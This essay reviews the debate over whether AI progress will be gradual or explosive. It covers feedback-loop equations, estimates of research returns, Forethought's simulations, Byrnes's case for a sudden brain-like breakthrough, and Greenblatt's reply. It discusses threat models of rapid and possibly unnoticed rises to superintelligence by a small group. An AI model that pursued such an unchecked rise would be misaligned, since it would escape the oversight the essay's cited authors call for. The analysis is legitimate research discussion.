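Christiano and Yudkowsky argued directly in 2021, over a few hours of online chat, and spent most of the time trying to find out where they disagreed. Christiano expected the world to become "pretty crazy" before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky wanted a claim specific enough to dispute. They settled on discussing a world that invests hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI, a scale that investment has since reached. Christiano expected fewer surprises like AlphaGo in such a world, because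 competitors would already have built the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could become so profitable under regulation.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on predictions for the next five years that would show who was right. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected a sudden catastrophe to follow it, so the same evidence would fit both views until very late.

Three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one thing they could bet on, whether AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and in July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. The result slightly supports Yudkowsky, because AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano had expected, but it does not show that the improvement came in one sudden step.

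The disagreement affects what people should do now. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says it is usually best to wait until a problem takes substantial form before working on it, and that anyone who wants to start earlier must show why AI is an exception. If Yudkowsky is right, it will be too late by the time the problem takes that form.

### Feedback loops that level off

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman (2023) questions whether AI self-improvement has to accelerate. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year making widgets, and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than sixteen years to recover the cost. The savings come too slowly to fund the next round of research and start a runaway. Companies routinely reinvest their profits in research, and this has not led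 to runaway growth.

Other feedback loops grow explosively and then reach a limit. Smartphone sales soared from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. Better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, yet chip progress has never run out of control. Newman expects AI to follow a series of such S-shaped curves, with the current one flattening well below superhuman ability.

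Newman also estimates that if AI does half the tasks in AI research, the effect is like having twice as many researchers, and at 90 per cent, ten times as many. Once AI does all the tasks, the number of chips available to run it sets the limit, and Newman roughly guesses a hundredfold increase. But the supply of chips for experiments would not grow at the same rate, human-written training data would run short, and each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Newman can imagine progress doubling in speed for several years, or the extra workers only keeping up the old pace. Still, he accepts that AI well beyond the best human researchers might set off a rapid rise within months or years.

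His examples show that feedback loops end, but not where. Smartphone sales levelled off because there are only so many people, and nobody knows the corresponding limit for intelligence. An AI that improved for three weeks and then levelled off far above human ability would still fit the foom scenario.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a different sceptical argument in the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They asked how many core abilities AI would need before it could speed up economic growth perhaps tenfold, and how many it had gained in the previous ten or fifteen years. They rejected the simplest form of gradualism, which extrapolates from the tiny share of the economy that AI has automated so far and puts full automation centuries away. The answer depends heavily on what counts as one ability, and AI has improved quickly since they spoke. The argument is also mainly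 about when such AI will arrive, and AI could still improve rapidly after a long wait.

### What would count against the gradual view

Hanson's view would be very hard to defend if one developer's AI kept improving faster than the rest of the industry combined, and rivals could not catch up by copying its methods or hiring its staff. Christiano's would be hard to defend if an AI suddenly did an entire research job when no AI could do even half of it a few months earlier. A one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it would refute his prediction, but by then the rise would be well under way.

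Newman proposes signs that could appear earlier. The most important is AI improving faster than spending on it grows. If progress continues only because budgets keep rising exponentially, self-improvement is not driving it, and progress will slow when the budgets level off. Rapid progress on a flat budget would be strong evidence of runaway self-improvement.

Newman would also watch how advanced AI's research work is, how much the best models depend on human-written data, and whether they stay cheap enough to run. In 2023 he believed that AI only did routine coding and prepared some training data. It now does considerably more, and reinforcement learning has made models less dependent on human writing. He considers both changes necessary for a takeoff but not sufficient.

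## The case for an explosion driven by automated AI research

Economists and AI companies now study a version of the intelligence explosion that starts with a company whose models can do all the work of its human researchers, rather than with a program that edits itself. The company runs a huge number of copies, which propose ideas, write code, run experiments and train a better model. Copies of the better model then take over the research. This is called a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips stays the same throughout. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

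This view keeps Yudkowsky's feedback loop and his idea that existing chips can yield large gains. It drops the idea that an AI must edit its own mind, since the copies build a successor by training it, much as human researchers do now. Forethought's argument relies only on the kinds of improvement that companies already make, such as better training methods, data and scaffolds, arriving faster and faster, and doesn't require a few brilliant insights. Several companies could automate their research at about the same time, so the argument doesn't assume a single winner, though one is possible.

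The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that models can produce. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the workforce would be equivalent to two million researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands.

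The estimate is generous in that it uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers, and assumes that an expert-level model would need no more compute to run than today's models. But the workforce would be enormous even at a small fraction of this size. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically.

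An explosion requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising after an initial jump, even though researchers find the easy improvements first.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard equation for this contest between more researchers and harder problems. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how ideas drive economic growth, and Ord gives the version that most models of an intelligence explosion start from:

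dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a given amount of compute. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The left-hand side is how fast efficiency rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage rate of progress halves each time A doubles.

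In most industries L grows only when companies hire more people. When AI does all the research, L equals C × A, where C is the company's compute, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also uses up the easier ideas, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises with every doubling if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

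Researchers usually express this balance as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows, even with AI doing all the work. The ratio has much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, except that researchers can try to measure it.

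Here r always has its usual meaning, λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but if λ is 1 and β is two thirds, the usual r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.33.

Ord also says the equation describes an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because if A is efficiency, a rising A means more AI researchers of the same ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues show that the same equation can describe smarter AI, but only if gains in ability are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

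### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. A thousandfold gain needs ten doublings, and the time they take depends heavily on r.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 21% shorter | The same | 19% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 11 days | 3 months | 14 months |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 13 months | 30 months | 74 months |

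Even the accelerating case takes more than a year, far longer than the weeks or hours of foom. After six months efficiency has risen only about fivefold, so the company would have plenty of time to notice that its research was speeding up. The range of r between stalling and exploding is also not narrow. If r is 1.1, each doubling is only about 6 per cent shorter than the last, and a thousandfold gain takes about two years.

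The accelerating case looks more like foom towards its end. If r stayed at 1.5, a second thousandfold gain would take about 40 days and a third about four days, and efficiency would become infinite after about fourteen and a half months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, because software must eventually approach some limit, and the time needed to produce each new model, including training and testing, limits how fast the loop can run.

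The times in the table also scale with the length of the first doubling, so whether the rise takes months or weeks depends on that starting pace as well as on r. If a new AI workforce cut the first doubling from three months to ten days, the thousandfold gain at r = 1.5 would take about six weeks.

### Estimating r from past progress

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r would be 2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r this way for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort.

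Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and for reinforcement learning the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. In an earlier study of chess programs, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83. Taken at face value, these figures make an explosion plausible, but in most of these fields they are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

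Chan and colleagues used the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

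A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is still about right even though the separate exponents are not. But the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With the same r and a λ of 1, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

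The data behind r are also weak. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere. For instance, the Transformer's "residual connections", which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, came from computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and no one has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

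Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on one company. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research input and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure avoids counting papers but leaves out what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

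Chan and colleagues describe errors that could push the estimates in either direction. Some methods, such as the Transformer, are scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit appears or grows only at large amounts of training compute. Since companies' compute grew quickly over the same years, some of the apparent improvement in software may be the effect of more chips, and r would then be lower once the chips stopped increasing. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out post-training and scaffolds, which have improved a lot. One outstanding AI researcher might also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case gains in ability would strengthen the loop more than the equation allows.

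Compute could be a much larger problem. When Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of experiment compute, all their estimates fall below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) get opposite answers about whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

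Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers should run experiments, because more statistical analysis of old data will not settle the question. One experiment would give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second experiment requires the resources of a frontier company, so few outsiders could run it.

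### How large the explosion might be

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the size and speed of an explosion. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but progress isn't 900 times as fast, because the AI researchers duplicate work and have to share the chips for experiments. In an earlier survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers' estimates of how much such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

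The simulation draws three main quantities at random from ranges that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. The immediate speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The value of r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software nears its limit. That limit, the most uncertain of the three, is between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first fully automated research system.

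Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of recent AI progress, counting progress from both software and chips. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, a model that works through hard problems step by step. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit at least three such years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in at least ten. They put the chance of three years' progress in four months at about 40 per cent, and the chance of ten years' progress in that time at about 10 per cent.

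These results are faster than the worked example mainly because of the initial speed-up. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of software at three months, so at eight times that pace the first doubling takes about 11 days. The thousandfold gain at r = 1.5 then takes about seven weeks instead of 13 months. Forethought counts that gain as three years of progress, and even at r = 0.8 it takes about nine months. So several years of progress could still happen within one year if r is below 1, although the acceleration wouldn't last.

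According to Forethought, AI would not make thirty years of progress in one year without a major new paradigm. This follows almost directly from the assumed limit on progress. Forethought counts a year of progress as a tenfold increase in the effective compute behind AI, so thirty years would take thirty such increases, and the simulation never allows more than sixteen. Davidson and Houlden admit that their estimate of the limit involves a fair amount of guesswork, so the conclusion is at least as uncertain. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are far more sceptical, and doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would last beyond a single tenfold gain.

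The simulation also assumes that the company buys no new chips, which understates the speed of progress, and that it never pauses to check whether its new models are safe, which overstates it. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the exact numbers, but even their 10 per cent case, ten years of progress in four months, is slower and smaller than what Yudkowsky described in 2008.

### More AI researchers or better ones

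The basic equation treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it can do on them with a given amount of compute. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less compute, but progress still waits for people to do the others. If capability improves without efficiency, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its supply of AI labour doesn't grow. AI doesn't have to take over every task in this version, as long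 as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates separate versions of r for efficiency and capability. The efficiency estimate is based mainly on how much less compute models now need to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete and estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the research work humans still do. This gives an r of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

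Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and both values were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. This percentage depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The calculation also leaves out training compute and experiment compute, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion even if both values were above 1.

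Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations, and knowing exactly how fast it is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing exactly how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing would remove almost none, although that trend gets far more attention. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

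### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any more chips or researchers. They trace a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model makes researchers more productive, and the researchers find better algorithms for the next model. Multiplying the strengths of these links shows whether an improvement is larger or smaller after one trip around the loop. A single weak link can prevent an explosion, a possibility that Good's argument does not account for.

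Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, but it has been getting stronger.

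The figures are rough. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute companies use for research, and they list figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods. Still, this is one of the few attempts to describe in advance how an approaching explosion would appear in data that companies already collect.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how AI research could accelerate for a while and then slow down again. Suppose that building a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to almost nothing, the total only halves. Progress would look spectacular for a few months, then slow because it depended on the other process. They expect such spurts because AI is likely to help most where it can check its results easily, as when it makes existing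 code run faster. A new model design is harder to check.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become superhuman at mathematics, coding and making training more efficient, while improving much more slowly at work where success is harder to verify. That could still be an explosion in AI research, but it would not produce the system in Yudkowsky's definition of foom.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold using a different model, which treats the loop as a property of the whole research system, including its people, chips and tests. In this model, a company that spends more on research can make fast progress without a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may grow too slowly at first for anyone to notice. How steeply benchmark scores rise is therefore weak evidence of whether the loop is self-amplifying.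 If companies learn enough from one another, the industry as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no single company is. The resulting explosion would be spread across the industry rather than local.

### What AI researchers expect

The equations leave out a lot that people inside AI companies know. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were in universities, and the rest were at other companies and non-profits.

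Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that and when. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. This could be because company researchers see stronger systems earlier, or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to join those companies. The interviews don't show which explanation is right.

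Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding and research AI systems to themselves. The most common reason was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten also mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers cannot do research at the same time. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Others thought companies would have to release their best models because they need revenue to satisfy investors. If the majority is right, publicly available models could be well behind the ones doing the research.

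The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. The team found some of the invitees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. The interviews took place more than a year ago, when participants described AI as able to handle software tasks of an hour or two. The interviews are better evidence of where researchers disagree than of how many hold each view today.

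### The September 2026 assessment

Chan and colleagues published the most prominent statement of this position in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Others include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

They conclude that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could trigger an intelligence explosion. They consider the evidence on diminishing returns fairly favourable to an explosion because of the estimates of r, but they consider the evidence on compute mixed. They cite theoretical work in which AI still produces an explosion when some tasks resist automation, provided it takes over the others quickly enough,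 but they have no data on which tasks would resist. They also have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop.

The list of names shows that the idea is no longer fringe, but it adds little new evidence. Eth and Davidson are among the authors, and the case for a high r relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so it shares their weaknesses. Several authors work for companies that benefit when people think AI is powerful, but the authors ask for measures that would restrict those companies.

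Chan and colleagues first recommend that governments find out what is happening inside AI companies, where the earliest signs would appear. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their spending between people and compute. These reports would also allow better estimates of r. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to slow an explosion, such as limits on how far AI abilities may rise within a given period. They acknowledge that a government could use badly designed powers to hold back every company except the one it favours.

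## The case for a sudden jump from a new kind of AI

The estimates of r describe progress in the methods companies use today, so they may not apply to an AI that learns in a different way. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends foom because he expects such an AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field. He thinks someone will instead discover a learning algorithm that works more like the human brain and needs very little compute. He thinks a small group could then go from work that almost nobody notices to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a week.

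### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He holds that the cortex starts with random connections and runs roughly the same learning algorithm everywhere. The algorithm must be fairly simple, he argues, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. Yet, as Yudkowsky also stressed, this one design was enough for people to invent everything from farming to computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation that could learn to see, talk and run a company, so Byrnes concludes that a very powerful algorithm has yet to be discovered.

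The brain shows that general learning is possible with little power and data, but it is less clear whether its method differs much from what developers already use. One reader replied that machine learning may already have found much of what the cortex does. The same reader noted that several rival designs match the Transformer but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another, who had worked on models of deeper brain regions, suspected that the missing part lies outside the cortex, in which case advanced AI might be a language model with something added. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that people may not be better than AI at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world, because they are born with useful biases.

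The way companies now improve their models gives Byrnes some support. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points to the effort companies put into expert-written examples and practice tasks, and infers that frontier systems still lack the core of learning that a general AI would need. An AI with that core could work out an unfamiliar job for itself, much as a person does.

### From unnoticed to superintelligent

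Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card to train and to run, whereas today's frontier models need large data centres. His guess amounts to a thousandth of the training compute of a leading model in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations if that model is GPT-4. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. He assumes that the AI would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person. At exactly 100 times, twenty years of growing up would take about ten weeks, so a two-week run needs a speed-up nearer 500. These numbers come from Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the article.

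He also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models automate AI research, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes argues that language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but that this also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do those things, developers could make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.

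Byrnes's version of foom doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In the usual story of automated research, the difficulty is high and rising, but the effort rises faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once the new kind of AI is discovered, so a few people could do the work. AI might help near the end and shorten the rise a little. He disagrees with both Yudkowsky and the gradualists on this point, because he thinks the important jump will already be over by the time an AI is brilliant at AI research.

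The rise would be local because the developers would have little reason to release early versions. They would not need customers to pay for chips, and their engineers' time would be better spent on the next improvement than on a release. Regulators who watched the big data centres would miss it, since tens of thousands of groups could afford the training once they knew the method. But only the fast end of Byrnes's range is foom in Yudkowsky's sense. If the rise took two years, rivals might well hear about the method and copy it cheaply.

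### Why has nobody found it already?

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits. But he points to ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. They are weaker evidence about an idea worth trillions of dollars, because nobody was spending billions to find them.

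Investors are now funding the search for a new kind of AI. According to Transformer, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised over $1 billion in 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build AI that learns from experience without imitating human data. AMI Labs, the start-up of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, also raised over $1 billion. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The investment makes a discovery more likely, but it also reduces the chance that an obscure group in a basement will get there first.

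A second objection is that language models will become superintelligent first. In the article, Byrnes simply states that they won't and that the world will find out quite soon. He gave more of his reasoning in a February 2026 interview, where he imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new human data. Humans in that position invented language, mathematics and science. Byrnes doubts that the models could, because they would have to keep changing their weights as they learned, and he thinks they would have no good way to choose the changes. In his view, notes in a model's working memory would not be enough for ideas that build on one another for years.

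In the same interview he withdrew the word "plateau" because language models keep improving at many things. He also said that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what they can now do. That concession weakens a forecast that depends on there being things language models will never do.

Others object that existing AI systems will discover the new method, which would make it one more step in automated AI research. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. He adds that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterward. But who makes it matters for foom, because if language models can invent a new kind of AI, several companies will already have powerful automated researchers, and the new AI would have to outpace them too.

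### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the longest critical reply under *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt accepts that a new kind of AI is possible but expects a poor version of it to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would produce useful but limited systems early on.

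Byrnes doubts that such a mixture would help, because a person who hears a confusing remark tries to understand it, whereas a model in pretraining learns to repeat it. Greenblatt answers that language models do apply what they learn by imitation to new situations, and that people also learn from one another's behaviour.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what would slow progress toward superintelligence. Byrnes challenges gradualists to name an obstacle that would let a new method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap could take a long time. He notes that language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took years to develop. Byrnes answers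 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the popular account of progress through many small improvements is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, it reflects language models' dependence on data and compute.

Greenblatt uses Go to estimate how long AI might take to cross the human range. He measures skill in standard deviations, where one standard deviation above the middle means better than about 84 per cent of players. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level, at two standard deviations, to strongly superhuman play, at seven and a half. He expects slower gains for future AI. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. He bases this figure partly on language models' exam results and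 gives it "huge error bars". At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

Whether the need for 300 times more compute would slow progress depends on how much the first capable version uses. If it already fills a large data centre, getting 300 times more would take years. If it runs on one gaming card, a company could get 300 more cards almost at once, and the largest companies could get 40,000. So Greenblatt's calculation is a good objection only if Byrnes is wrong about how much compute that version would need. Neither man can show how much that is, because nobody has discovered the method yet.

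Another reader argued that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. An AI with half of them should then already be worth something. Byrnes replied that such an AI would look like a curiosity until it could do things that language models can't. This is a fair answer, but it makes the short gap between impressive results and superintelligence partly a matter of definition. The better language models become, the closer a new AI has to be to superintelligence before it impresses anyone, and the smaller its lead over everything else when it gets there.

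Greenblatt put the chance of a very strict version of the scenario at about 3 per cent. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 leading data-centre chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. Most of Byrnes's own range is slower than this, so the estimate applies to only part of his view. Greenblatt gave about a 10 per cent chance that AI would suddenly jump ahead by at least two years' worth of progress before it could fully automate AI research, and said that people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

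### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how an important idea can stay hidden. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dated from 1859 and was still unproved, despite a $1 million prize. He added that the eventual proof need not be complicated, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took great effort to find.

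On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines, in a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

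Byrnes was right that everyone can fail to solve a problem for a very long time even when a solution is within reach. But the proof doesn't show that the missing idea was simple. Its length is weak evidence either way, because computer-checked proofs spell out tiny steps, and this one shrank more than 200-fold in five days. Even a short proof would be weak evidence that intelligence has a simple core, because mathematicians had an exact statement to prove, whereas AI researchers are looking for an algorithm they can't yet describe.

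The proof is more informative about language models, and there it weakens Byrnes's case, because a search engine or a programming library doesn't outpace a mathematician on the most famous problem in the field. Before the proof appeared, Ruthenis argued in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that if language models' original work in mathematics can keep growing without limit, the same may be true of original work in general, and they could then invent kinds of AI that go beyond deep learning.

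Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because software can check every step of a proof. Researchers can judge a new learning algorithm only by training it, and Byrnes thinks it may look useless until late. But if training needs only a gaming graphics card, AI systems could test thousands of such algorithms. Byrnes's low estimate of compute therefore makes it more likely that language models will find the new method before a small human team does.

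The result is still compatible with Byrnes's thought experiment about the sealed box. Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics and was working on a question a human had posed. In the interview, Byrnes allowed that a language model might come up with a major new concept when existing knowledge had almost reached it. He denied that the model could then spend months building a new field on that concept without putting the concept into its weights, and one proof doesn't test that claim.

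### What to watch for

Byrnes says, for example, that language models will never write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A success would refute his premise, but a failure would prove little, because hardly any people can do this either. A group of language models that spent years developing a new science from its own ideas would also refute the premise. It would weaken his view if a brain-like algorithm appeared but improved slowly over several years in large data centres, or worked best as an addition to a language model.

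The clearest confirmation of Byrnes's view would be a program that started with no human text and learned a language on a handful of chips, from about as much experience as a child gets. If its developers then took it past the best human experts within months, Byrnes would have been right about nearly everything. If language models stopped getting better at work tasks for months despite growing budgets, that would support only his premise that they are the wrong kind of AI.

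He expects the new method to arrive between 2030 and 2050 and to look like a minor research topic until shortly before superintelligence, so a lack of news about it is not evidence against his view. In the interview he compared it to rocket research in a world of aeroplanes, where a new heat tile doesn't make any aeroplane fly better. People who judge every new algorithm by whether it improves language models could overlook the new method for the same reason.

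## Whether a trained model can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that replaces its own memory algorithm assumes the AI is an ordinary program, made of parts with separate jobs. In such a program, a programmer can find the routine that stores and retrieves records, work out why it is slow, and replace it without changing the rest.

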